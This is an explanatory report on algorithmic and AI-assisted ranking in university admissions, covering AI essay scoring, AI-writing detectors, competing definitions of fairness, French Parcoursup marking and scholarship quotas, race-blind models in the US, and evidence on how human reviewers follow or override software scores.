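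Four hours for 1,200 applicants is 12 seconds each, slightly less than the 14 seconds the model took. Nobody can read a 500-word statement in that time. The coordinator could check that a quotation supported the model's score, but because the model had chosen the quotations, this would rarely reveal strengths it had missed. Aggarwal and colleagues call human review essential, and the coordinator made every selection, but the study did not formally compare the model's scores with human ones. Scores from three OpenAI models also differed most for the weaker statements, by an average of four points or more out of 18 for those scoring below 10, and these applicants were at the bottom of the coordinator's list.

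Virginia Tech's arrangement leaves much more to people, because someone still reads and scores every answer.

### When applicants use AI too

Even a perfect scorer can only measure the essay. Suppose the quality of essays that applicants write alone has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a reader's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays is

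2² ÷ (2² + 1.5²) = 64 percent.

If AI help brings weak essays closer to strong ones and halves the spread, the share of score variance that reflects differences between essays falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 2.25), or 31 percent. Most of the variation in scores would then come from reader error, even though the reader is as careful as before. Some of the remaining differences between essays would also reflect how skilfully applicants used a chatbot.

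Isley and colleagues used GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for stylistic patterns typical of AI, to check for AI use in 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade AI use and required applicants to sign a statement that they had complied. The figure was 69 percent for international applicants and 39 percent for domestic ones. Essay quality rose after ChatGPT appeared, particularly among international applicants. Grammar, style and clarity improved more than content did.

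In the British study, the combined machine marks correlated significantly with 20 of 33 measurable features of the text, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, while human marks correlated with only five. If that also holds for admissions essays, AI help will raise the scores machines give more than those people give. UNC's score is especially vulnerable to this because it measures writing quality, which chatbots improve most easily.

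People can prefer AI-written essays too. In a small Korean study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored 30 essays by students and language models. All three gave the students' essays the lowest average total, although the students did best on creativity of content.

Applicants to the policy programme who used AI did not gain an advantage overall. After adjusting for about 400 characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. For a typical AI user, who submitted 2.3 such essays, the estimated reduction was about 3.5 points. The adjustment can't rule out differences between applicants that were not recorded in their files.

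The admissions office did not use a detector, so any penalty must have come from readers' suspicions. In an experiment, the officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for the essay's quality and GPTZero's result. When the researchers controlled for suspicion and quality, essays that were actually AI-written showed no clear difference in ratings from the others. An applicant who writes without AI but sounds like a chatbot could therefore also lose marks.

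Officers often guessed wrong about which essays were AI-written. Half of the essays in the experiment probably were. Of the essays officers thought were human-written, GPTZero classified about 30 percent as AI-written. Of those they suspected were AI-written, it classified about 32 percent as human-written.

### Errors in detection

A university might hope to replace these guesses with detection software. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026) ran the detector GPTZero on 6,000 essays from 2,364 applicants to one American medical school. Half the essays came from 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half from 2023–24. GPTZero estimated the probability that a person had written the whole essay, and the researchers counted those below 50 percent.

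Among the main personal statements, 12.3 percent fell below that line in 2023–24, compared with 2.7 percent in 2021–22. Almost none of the earlier applicants could have used AI tools, so most of the 2.7 percent were probably false alarms. If the same rate applied in 2023–24, more than one in five flagged statements would be false alarms. At that rate, the detector would have flagged about 136 of the school's 5,055 applications that year even if nobody had used AI.

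A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. Isley and colleagues counted only essays that GPTZero classified as AI-written with high confidence, and GPTZero flagged virtually none from before ChatGPT. But a stricter threshold also misses more AI-written text, and it may miss an applicant who rewrites a chatbot's draft while catching one who pastes it unchanged.

The evidence on applicants whose first language isn't English is mixed. At the medical school, the detector rated essays by applicants who needed a visa as less likely to be written by a human. Spies and colleagues could not tell whether these applicants used AI more or whether the detector mistook their style for a chatbot's, as earlier research suggests it might. Isley and colleagues found no higher rate of false alarms among international applicants. Their result is better evidence because they had essays from before ChatGPT for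 comparison, but it applies to one programme and a strict threshold.

Unlike the policy programme, the medical school showed no clear link between the detector's result and admission. However, the estimate came from 815 applicants, of whom the school accepted only 79, and is too imprecise to rule out either a substantial advantage or a substantial penalty. Spies and colleagues advise against using detectors on individual applicants and suggest changing a question if many people seem to answer it with AI.

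Applicants often can't tell whether a college uses a detector. Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income applicants, reports in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* that students try to learn what AI prose sounds like so that they can avoid it. The rules also conflict, since the Common Application treats AI-generated content as fraud while some colleges allow applicants to use AI to support their own ideas. Outside admissions, Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes writers who say that editors' detection tools falsely flagged their work and who don't know why.

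Some universities now ask for fewer essays. UNC removed its two short-answer questions for 2026–27 but kept the main Common Application essay (College Transitions, *2026-27 UNC Chapel Hill Supplemental Essays*, 2026). Georgia Tech and the University of Georgia have also dropped additional essays (95.5 WSB, *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays*, 2026). UNC and Georgia Tech say they wanted to simplify the application, and neither gives AI as the reason.

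In autumn 2025, the California Institute of Technology instead introduced a chatbot that conducts video interviews with applicants about the research projects they submit. Faculty members review the recordings.

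## When is a ranking of applicants fair?

Language models and people sometimes give different scores to essays by pupils who are still learning English. The difference alone doesn't show whose scores are unfair, because that depends on the definition of fairness. Several definitions are in common use, and a university usually can't satisfy all of them.

### Four definitions and a conflict

The simplest definition of fairness is equal admission rates, so a university that admits 20 percent of the applicants from one group should admit 20 percent from every other. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of methods, applies the idea to ordered lists. A university might require a proportional share of women among its top four candidates, or a proportional share at every point down to fourth place. The stricter version matters if interviews or offers go out in rank order, because the looser one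 allows women's places to be the lowest of the four. France's platform applies its minimum for scholarship holders in the stricter way, all the way down the list.

Requiring equal admission rates across groups ignores whether applicants can do the course. Equal chances for equally qualified applicants means that qualified people from different groups are equally likely to get in. Calibration means that if 70 percent of the applicants with a certain score in one group are qualified, the same is true of applicants with that score in other groups. Consistency between similar individuals compares applicants without regard to group, and means that those with similar records get similar results.

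Suppose a course has 45 places and two groups of 100 people apply. Group 1 has 60 qualified members and group 2 has 30. If the university admits half of the qualified applicants in each group, it takes 30 people from group 1 and 15 from group 2. Every qualified applicant has the same chance, but the admission rates are 30 and 15 percent. To make the rates equal, the university would have to take 22 or 23 people from each group. Even if everyone admitted were qualified, a qualified applicant in group 2 would then have about twice the chance of one in group 1. That also breaks consistency, because applicants with the same record would have different chances depending on their group.

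In practice a university doesn't know who is qualified and has to rely on a score. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 80 people in group 1 and 20 in group 2 score high. The score is calibrated, because in both groups 70 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers are qualified. Group 1 therefore has 60 qualified applicants and group 2 has 30. If the university fills 45 places at random from the 100 high scorers, it will admit about 36 people from group 1 and 9 from group 2. But 16 of the 30 qualified applicants in group 2 have low scores, compared with 4 of the 60 in group 1, so a qualified applicant in group 2 is half as likely to be admitted as one in group 1.

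| Policy | Places, group 1 and group 2 | Admission rates | Chance for a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the qualified in each group | 30 and 15 | 30% and 15% | 50% and 50% |
| Equal admission rates | 23 and 22 | 23% and 22% | 38% and 73% |
| Random choice among high scorers | 36 and 9 | 36% and 9% | 42% and 21% |

The conflict would disappear if both groups had the same share of qualified members and the score identified them equally well. It therefore matters why the figures are 60 and 30. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains that a gap between groups can come from the selection rule, the outcome it targets, the information it uses or real differences in preparation, for example because some applicants went to schools with fewer resources. If another 30 people in group 2 could do the course but have records that hide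 it, both groups really have 60 qualified members. The policy in the first row then gives a qualified person in group 2 a 25 percent chance, not 50.

School marks are an imperfect guide to who is qualified. Denmark ranks applicants by their school average but also lets them apply through a second quota, in which people assess them. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) reports that students admitted through the second quota have lower averages but higher graduation rates. They are also older and chose that route, so human assessment may not be the only reason for their higher graduation rates. Still, a university that defined "qualified" by marks alone would have undervalued many of them.

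Tests for equal chances have a similar problem. *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School* (2026) sorts more than 11,000 applications into tenths by an academic index and compares admission rates by race within each tenth. The rates differ, and the study concludes that the school selected on race or on something the index did not measure, but comparing rates can't show which.

### How unfairness enters

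In France, differences in marking between schools are a large part of the problem. Pupils sit the exams in their specialist subjects in June, too late for admissions boards to see the results, so the boards rely mainly on marks from pupils' own teachers. Courbon and Gumbs consider harmonising these marks the central issue for fairness. Even a small difference in marking can change the ranking. In the earlier example, applicant A led B by 14.4 to 14.2, but B would have ranked higher if B's teachers had marked a quarter of a point more generously.

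Sciences Po Bordeaux deals with this by subtracting the class average from the pupil's mark. If a school adds c points to every mark, a pupil's mark m and the class average a both rise by c, and the score doesn't change:

(m + c) − (a + c) = m − a

However, the subtraction removes real differences between classes. A good pupil in an exceptionally strong class gets a low score, below that of a pupil in a weaker class who knows no more. The school's figures show a two-thirds drop in candidates from the most privileged tenth of French schools, though the scale may not explain all of it. Courbon and Gumbs want the ministry to offer all programmes a tool based on the gap from the class average.

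A ranking can also discriminate through proxies. At St George's, surnames stood in for race. French law calls this indirect discrimination, which covers criteria that look neutral but are likely to put people at a particular disadvantage because of, for example, where they live or how poor they are. In education, the law allows differences based on place of residence only if they serve a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means.

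Missing information can also lower an applicant's score without anyone intending it. Suppose applicants average 12 out of 20, and two of them have 16. Very high marks are often partly luck, so the best estimate of each person's ability is between 12 and 16. If the first applicant has a long record that makes the mark 80 percent reliable, the estimate is 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 15.2. If the second has a short record that makes the mark 50 percent reliable, the estimate is 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 14. The second applicant's estimate is 1.2 points lower because the university knows less about them.

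A standardised test can supply some of the missing information, but only for people who can take it. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) models this trade-off mathematically. Giving each group a target share of places improves diversity but does not make the information about each group equally good.

Applicants also get unequal help. French families who can afford it increasingly hire private coaches, sometimes three years before the pupil would start university. Coaches need no qualifications, and Courbon and Gumbs report that some have close links to for-profit colleges, whose courses they recommend as a safe alternative to Parcoursup. French boards often give the motivation statement little weight, so coaching probably helps more with choosing subjects and programmes than with writing. In the United States, where essays matter more,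 help with writing could affect the ranking itself.

### Should the board see the applicant's school?

French boards can see which school each applicant attended. They might use this to adjust for severe or generous marking, or to favour pupils from famous schools. The dispute over hiding the school's name began in Parcoursup's first year, when a senator, the head of the council in Seine-Saint-Denis, north-east of Paris, and a group of unions and associations complained to the Defender of Rights, an independent authority that handles discrimination cases.

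In the resulting decision, the Défenseur des droits (2019) warned that favouring or disfavouring applicants based on their school's location could amount to discrimination if it led a programme to exclude them. AEF info (2020), an education news agency, quotes a blunter passage, under which boards can never use the school criterion, even as a secondary factor, to reject applicants from schools they consider less prestigious.

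The ministry responded by withholding applicants' names, addresses and ages, which the Défenseur des droits (2023) describes as partial anonymisation, but it left their schools visible. The national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2021), questioned the consequences of that choice. An earlier proposal in the Assemblée nationale to hide the school reported sharp criticism from pupils, students and secondary-school teachers.

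Officials from the higher-education and schools ministries, and heads of institutions, told the deputies Courbon and Gumbs that they wanted boards to keep seeing which school an applicant attended. They said this lets a board award the *cordées de la réussite* bonus to pupils from partner schools and better judge what support an applicant had. Parents' federations and teachers' organisations wanted the school's name removed because it could bias the board. Courbon and Gumbs agreed with the parents and teachers, and in February 2026 they proposed deleting the school from the file and introducing a single national standard for marking.

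Parcoursup's ethics committee also considers anonymity desirable, but says schools would have to harmonise their marking first. In April 2026, Roussel and colleagues recommended a standardised form of continuous assessment, modelled on the one used for vocational diplomas.

The committee's point about the order has merit. A board that knows a school marks severely can allow for that, and hiding the school's name would remove the only explanation for a good pupil's modest marks. But nobody outside the board can tell this correction apart from a preference for famous schools, even with the weights that the Cour des comptes estimated.

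Universities may be able to allow for differences in marking without seeing the school's name. According to AEF info, the Cour des comptes favoured hiding the school and having Parcoursup calculate a more objective criterion to replace it. One method is to compare each school's marks with its pupils' results in a national exam. If its pupils average 14 in class and 12 in the exam, while the class and exam averages are equal nationally, the school probably marks about two points generously. France already has an early national paper in French, and pupils sat the first early paper in mathematics in June 2026. The correction would be rough in other subjects, but it would apply equally to every applicant from the school, and others could check it.

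The bonus for partner schools is a weaker reason to show the school's name. Pupils can already declare on their application that they took part in the scheme, so the platform could send the board only that fact.

### What scholarship quotas change

In 2025, 12,711 programmes had quotas that set a minimum share of scholarship holders. The ministry estimates that 17,041 school leavers on scholarships entered a programme that year that would probably not have made them an offer in the main round without the quotas. The estimate was 17,577 for 2024 and 14,580 for 2023.

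About a quarter of French *lycée* pupils hold scholarships. If the same is true of the 648,000 school leavers who confirmed choices in 2025, the 17,041 who benefited from the quota were roughly one in ten of the scholarship holders. Most of the others may not have needed the quota, or may have ranked too low for it to help. Without the quota, many of the 17,041 would still have received an offer elsewhere.

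The French reports disagree on how much quotas achieve. Roussel and colleagues say that they strongly compensate for social inequalities in admission, and that in three-quarters of programmes the minimum quota is now two percentage points above the share of scholarship holders among applicants. Researchers who spoke to Courbon and Gumbs thought the effect on access to higher education, particularly to selective courses, was very modest. Both can be right, because 17,000 better offers matter a lot to the people who receive them but barely change the social make-up of a national student body.

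Some programmes aim well above the required minimum share of scholarship holders. The political science degree at Paris 1, for example, set a target of 33 percent when the education authority required only 9 percent. The quotas do not cover students who already hold a university scholarship and want to change course, although the platform can identify them. Courbon and Gumbs propose including them.

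A quota for scholarship holders gives an advantage to one of two applicants whom the board judged equal. That is inconsistent unless holding a scholarship is itself a relevant difference, for example because a mark of 14 earned in harder circumstances suggests more ability. Of the two deputies, Courbon finds positive discrimination questionable in principle but accepts it as a remedy for the school system's failures, while Gumbs considers it indispensable as long as some pupils can't yet show what they are capable of.

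The ethics committee has found that neither the Parcoursup procedure nor the programmes' ranking methods discriminate by social or geographical origin. The committee says disadvantaged pupils enter prestigious courses less often because they apply to fewer of them or accept their offers less often. A fairer formula would therefore solve only part of the problem. The finding doesn't settle whether the marks used in the formula are fair, and the committee wants schools to harmonise them. An overall result could also hide discrimination in individual programmes.

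Applicants can face different odds even if every board treats them alike. In 2025, 11.1 percent of school leavers in the Paris region received no offer, compared with 5.8 percent elsewhere. Roussel and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the region's courses, many of which attract applicants from all over France and too few of which are vocational. If the region's rate had matched the rate elsewhere, 7,300 more school leavers would have received an offer.

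### Removing race from an American model

In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that race-conscious admissions, which many universities had used to increase diversity, were unconstitutional. Universities have had to remove race as a criterion, and a ranking model trained on applicants' race could no longer use it.

The following year, Lee, Harvey and colleagues simulated the change in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, using 59,833 applications from four admissions cycles at the university that introduced the 1-to-10 score. They trained a model on three cycles to predict who would be admitted, then applied it to the 15,540 applications from the fourth. The 20 percent of applicants with the highest predicted chances formed a "top pool" for staff to review first. They then repeated this without the 12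 items of data on race and ethnicity, and again without 29 items that applicants can't control, including race, sex, family background and type of school.

| Share of the group (%) | Under-represented minorities | Low-income | First in family at college | Admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16 | 32 | 20 | 21 |
| Top pool, all data | 53 | 31 | 27 | 47 |
| Top pool, without race | 20 | 26 | 26 | 49 |
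| Top pool, without uncontrollable data | 15 | 16 | 11 | 46 |

When the model could not use race, the number of under-represented minority applicants (Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander) in the top pool fell from about 1,650 to about 620. The average test result in the pool rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT, a common admission test scored out of 1600. By comparison, leaving out the applicant's intended subject hardly changed the share of these minorities.

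Whether the race-blind model is less fair depends on the definition of fairness. The model with all the data placed about 65 percent of minority applicants in the top pool, compared with 11 percent of the others. The model without race placed about 25 and 19 percent there, which is closer to equal rates. Minority applicants still make up a slightly larger share of its top pool than of all applicants, but that share is far from the 51 percent among the students the university had admitted.

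The finding on merit also has limits. Test scores near the top of the scale leave little room for improvement, and many applicants did not submit any. The other measure, whether the university admitted or waitlisted the applicant, reflects decisions made when the university could still consider race. The simulation also concerns the order of review, not admission. The researchers assume that the order matters because the class can fill up before staff reach equally good applicants further down, but they could not measure how often this happens. Early reports after the ruling showed large falls in minority enrolment at some selective colleges but not others.

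Removing race can also make a model less able to correct for bias. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for pupils of one race. A model trained on data that includes race and later college grades can learn that these pupils do better than their letters suggest, and raise their predicted grades. A race-blind model has to interpret letters the same way for all pupils. This argument doesn't apply to a model that only predicts past admissions decisions, because it has no later grades to learn from.

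Race-blind alternatives have had limited success. Xiang and Rubin (2015), in *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System*, used data on American law students from the 1990s to simulate transferring the advantage from Black applicants to applicants from poorer families. The simulation predicted large falls in the number of Black students at the top law schools. The University of California, Los Angeles, where state law already banned racial preferences, adopted holistic review in 2006 after public protests. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* finds that this raised the minority share of admitted students by about 3 percentage points, but mainly changed which applicants were admitted within each racial group.

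Another possible response is to use less information. In the theoretical model of *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023), a college that values diversity requires test scores while it can consider race. If considering race is banned, the college may prefer to ignore scores altogether because they are correlated with race, even though it then knows less about every applicant.

*Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) follows people who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002, before and after California's ban on affirmative action took effect in 1998. After the ban, minority applicants enrolled at lower-quality colleges, and fewer of them completed a degree. Supporters of the ban had argued that these students would do better at less demanding colleges.

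### Equally accurate models, different applicants

Group averages say little about what happens to one person. To study this, Lee and colleagues trained the model with all the data 1,000 times, each time on a different random sample drawn from the same past applications. For each applicant they calculated how often the versions agreed:

agreement = 1 − (2 × M₁ × M₀) ÷ (M × (M − 1))

M is the number of versions, M₁ the number that put the applicant in the top pool and M₀ the number that did not. If all 1,000 versions produce the same outcome, the value is 1. If 975 produce one outcome and 25 the other, it is about 0.95, which the researchers took as the minimum for a consistent result. An even split gives about 0.5.

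9 percent of applicants were consistently in the top pool, and 60 percent were consistently outside it. For the other 31 percent, the result depended on which past applications were in the sample. Since the pool always holds 20 percent of applicants, more than half of the people in it were there partly by chance. When the ranking did not use race, the share of applicants with inconsistent results rose to 42 percent, and only 5 percent were always or nearly always in the pool. This is probably because race had separated applicants' predicted chances, and without it more of them were close to the cut-off.

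This agrees with Lee and colleagues' later study of the same university, in which two versions of the score put most applicants in different tenths. Such a ranking treats similar individuals inconsistently, though it need not harm any particular group. An applicant just outside the pool may have as good a record as someone just inside it, and the university can give no reason for the different outcomes except the sample it happened to use.

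The researchers suggest trying an average of many versions, which would make the ranking more stable but can't remove a bias that all the versions share. They also tested a fixed formula that ranked applicants by the most advanced mathematics they had studied and then by test score. It produces the same list every time, but only 37 percent of its top pool had been admitted or waitlisted, compared with 47 percent for the model. Putting mathematics first was also a judgment, and another reasonable person could have chosen differently.

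### Are people fairer, and who can check?

Human selectors have biases too. A study of Oxford admissions, cited in Lee and colleagues' simulation paper, used interviews and observation and found that unconscious bias led to disproportionately high admission rates for applicants who were white, male or from the professional class. Another study, of selective American colleges, found that Asian applicants were less likely to be admitted than white applicants with comparable test scores, grades and activities. Preferences for alumni's children and for certain regions explained part of the gap.

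Direct comparisons of people and algorithms on the same applicants are rarer. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) makes one for job applicants, of whom at most about 13 percent were Black or Hispanic. Black and Hispanic people made up 10 percent of those selected by human screeners, 14 percent of those selected by an algorithm without data on race, ethnicity or gender, and 24 percent when the algorithm had these data. Removing the data also made the algorithm's predictions less accurate. The employer could check those predictions against what happened later in hiring, whereas most admissions models only reproduce earlier selectors' decisions.

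Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms should also make discrimination easier to prove. People may lie about why they rejected someone, or may not know. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one detail of an application and run the algorithm again, as Joe Collier did at St George's. The investigator can also examine the data used to train it and the outcome it was told to predict. This works even for a model too complex to understand from its code, because the investigator only has to test what it does.

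A weighted formula is easier still to check, but an audit of this kind can miss a proxy. Changing an applicant's race on the form will have no effect if the model has no field for race, even if the applicant's school or surname carries the same information. GRADE gave zero weight to sex and ethnic origin, but it could still have used proxies for them. Investigators would also need to compare results across groups and then decide which definition of fairness to apply, since the admission rates of 30 and 15 percent in the earlier example are fair under one definition but not another.

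An audit also requires access. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to keep their training data and every other component of the algorithm for inspection, and they warn that without such rules discrimination could become harder to detect. In 2018, the French Defender of Rights asked eight higher-education institutions in Paris how they had chosen their applicants, and only four replied. The office found no fully automated procedure, but most of the universities it approached had not supplied the details it requested.

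When people can change an algorithm's output, the formula explains only part of the result. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a university with proper records could at least see each case in which a reviewer overrode the score, though it would still have to ask the reviewer why.

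## Do human reviewers correct the ranking or follow it?

A university that records every override can tell when its reviewers rejected a score, but not how the score affected their decisions when they agreed with it. A reviewer who agreed may have read the file and reached the same view, or may have glanced at the score and moved on.

### How a score affects judgement

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) traces the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and notes that the starting number can be irrelevant to the question. As a simple model, suppose that a reviewer sees a score s, would have given the file x without seeing it, and moves only a fraction k of the way from one to the other:

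final score = s + k × (x − s)

If the software shows 11, the reviewer would have given 15 without seeing it, and k is 0.5, the applicant gets 13, halfway between the two. If the board interviews everyone with 14 or more, this applicant doesn't get an interview, even though the reviewer read the file and thought the software's score was too low. *BiasEye* notes that the first files a reviewer reads can also act as anchors.

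A reviewer with automation bias doesn't check enough to form a separate view. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output despite contrary evidence, for example by refusing an applicant whose transcript shows that the software misread a grade. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a useful tool after seeing it fail.

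Triage affects decisions even if reviewers have neither bias, because it determines which files they see.

### A triage example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for 500 places and a tool ranks them. The board has time to read 1,000 files, so it reads those around the cut-off, where it expects the closest decisions.

| Position in the ranking | Applicants | Does anyone read the file? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
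| 1–250 | 250 | No | All get a place |
| 251–1,250 | 1,000 | Yes | 250 get a place |
| 1,251–10,000 | 8,750 | No | None gets a place |

At ten minutes a file, the board spends 167 hours reading 1,000 files instead of 1,667 hours reading all 10,000. The other 9,000 decisions are made without anyone reading the applicant's file.

Even a good tool can do harm in this arrangement. Suppose only 1 percent of the applicants refused unread would have won a place after a full reading. That is about 88 people (0.01 × 8,750 = 87.5), equivalent to more than one in six of the 500 places. The university still fills every place, so the problem doesn't show up in its admission figures.

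The board can also appear to use a lot of judgement. If the ranking alone had decided, the remaining 250 places would have gone to the applicants ranked 251st to 500th. If the board replaces 100 of them with lower-ranked applicants, it changes the result for 200 of the 1,000 applicants whose files it reads, an override rate of 20 percent. The rate across all 10,000 applicants is 2 percent. Neither figure includes the 88, because nobody had a chance to override their refusals. GRADE's users in Texas reduced this risk by briefly checking low-scoring files.

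Reuben Binns and Michael Veale discuss such processes in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on European rules about automated decisions. They raise five complications, all of which arise in this example:

- A process can have adequate human input in general but leave some people, here the 9,000, to software alone.
- The decision could be the software's sorting of the files or the board's approval of the final list.
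- The sorting could count as significant because it might cost any applicant a place, or only for those who lose one.
- Software can rule out a result before anyone who might have chosen it becomes involved.
- Attention to the final step can distract from the earlier ones.

Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, adds that automation bias can weaken the human judgement that remains.

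Binns and Veale's argument shows why saying that people made the final decision can be true of the list as a whole but misleading for most of the applicants on it. It doesn't show that triage is wrong, since a board with 167 hours has to ration its reading somehow.

### A field experiment in admissions

The best test of how admissions staff respond to a score comes from the American university with the 1-to-10 scale. In the 2022 regular admissions round, Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of the university's two models would supply the score for each of 19,545 applications. Officers did not know which model had produced the score they saw. Deliberately showing them a worse score would have been unethical, so the researchers used cases where the two similarly accurate models disagreed.

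The models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants, by about two points on average. About 4.4 percent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the higher score, compared with 4.0 percent when officers saw the lower one. Officers who followed the score would admit more applicants when shown the higher one, but this difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

The effect of showing a score also didn't grow with the gap between the two models' scores, although a strong effect should have. Among applicants whom the second model scored higher, showing that score raised the admission rate from 2.0 to 5.7 percent when the gap was four points, but lowered it from 4.7 percent to zero when the gap was five. These groups were small, and the inconsistent results suggest chance. The researchers also found no clear effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least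 one model, or within any demographic group they examined.

The result is reassuring, but it is less conclusive than it looks because few applicants are admitted. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. At the upper end, the higher score would raise an applicant's chance of admission from roughly 4 to 5 percent, an increase of about a quarter.

The experiment also compared one score with another, so it can't show what officers would have decided without any score. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers largely ignored the score or used it but treated small differences as unimportant. Officers who dismiss the difference between a 6 and an 8 might still react to one between a 2 and a 9, but few applicants had gaps that large.

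Conditions at this university favoured independent judgement. The officers were experienced and had essays and recommendation letters to read. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where they should focus, and no score eliminated anyone. The experiment didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show which of them mattered.

### Following biased recommendations in hiring

People followed software much more closely in a hiring experiment. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 people online and got usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and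 one from the other.

Participants first chose without recommendations. In three later rounds, they saw the résumés next to simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of racial bias. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates (%) | How often participants did (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 |
| Balanced | 50 | 49 |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74 | 75 |
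| Complete bias towards white candidates | 100 | 90 |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26 | 25 |
| Complete bias towards the other group | 0 | 9 |

When the recommendations were completely one-sided, participants went against them about 10 percent of the time for high-status jobs and about 15 percent of the time for low-status ones. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were strongly influenced by them. They were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the software always favoured the other group.

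The design made the software easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could accept the recommendations without choosing weaker candidates. They were also doing a paid online task and had no responsibility for whom an employer hired. The experiment therefore shows how software can settle close decisions, but it is weaker evidence that people will follow software when it contradicts what they read. Selective admissions does, however, produce many close decisions near the cut-off. Participants had less than a minute per résumé, compared with two and a half minutes in the Bordeaux example.

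*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) uses evidence from a working recruitment platform to compare recruiters searching a database of CVs, software matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from the software alone, and the lists were fairer when people deliberated more. Recruiters who deliberated more may also have been filling different jobs, so deliberation may not explain the whole difference.

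Following a tool can also be the right choice. *Better Together* (2025) reports two hiring experiments that compared finalists chosen by ordinary résumé screening with finalists chosen using reports of AI-conducted interviews. The second group passed the final human interview about 20 percentage points more often. The gain may come from the interview rather than the AI, since an interview supplies information that a résumé lacks, particularly for the early-career technical jobs where the study found the reports most useful. Recruiters would probably have chosen worse finalists if they had overridden the reports more often.

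### The effect of time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested the effect of a deadline with logic puzzles in which participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Some saw the software's recommendation before deciding, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some had no help, and others got a mixture. In an experiment with 316 people, some also worked against a timer. Those under time pressure answered faster but followed wrong recommendations more often when they saw the recommendation first. The researchers did not see this pattern among people without the timer.

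In an earlier experiment with 159 people, a timer appeared in some five-minute blocks and not in others. Once participants had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same after the timer disappeared. If admissions readers react similarly, giving them more time for difficult files may not help much once they are used to rushing.

People who relied too much on the software in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis, people who resisted wrong recommendations were more accurate with the software's help than either the software alone or people without it, while those who relied on it too much were not. A board's average override rate could therefore hide the difference between a member who checks files carefully and one who accepts every recommendation.

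Anchoring is one possible explanation for the effect of time. Adjusting away from a number takes effort, and people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested extra time as a remedy in two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Swaroop and colleagues report that the extra time helped people make predictions that better fitted their own knowledge.

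Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, doubts that experiments on AI advice can identify anchoring, because researchers observe only whether a person disagrees with the AI. Someone who agrees may have adjusted too little from the AI's prediction, or may sensibly be following it unless there is a clear reason not to. In one experiment Collins discusses, participants had a chance to improve on the AI's predictions because they could see students' study hours, social hours and educational support, which researchers had left out of the AI's training data. Admissions reviewers have a similar advantage when the file includes an essay or an explanation of family circumstances that the model did not use, but only if they have time to read it.

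### Staff who caught faulty scores

The strongest evidence that staff can correct a faulty score comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, which workers could skip only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores, which allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study how workers responded to them, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

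The workers used the score. They continued to investigate about 45 percent of reports overall, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among cases that met the threshold for mandatory investigation. They also often overrode the tool, declining to investigate 34 percent of the cases it marked as mandatory and 43 percent of those it had marked by mistake.

Workers were especially good at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Of the families they investigated in this range, more than half of those with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the rest. These overrides seem to have improved decisions. Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high, except in the top range.

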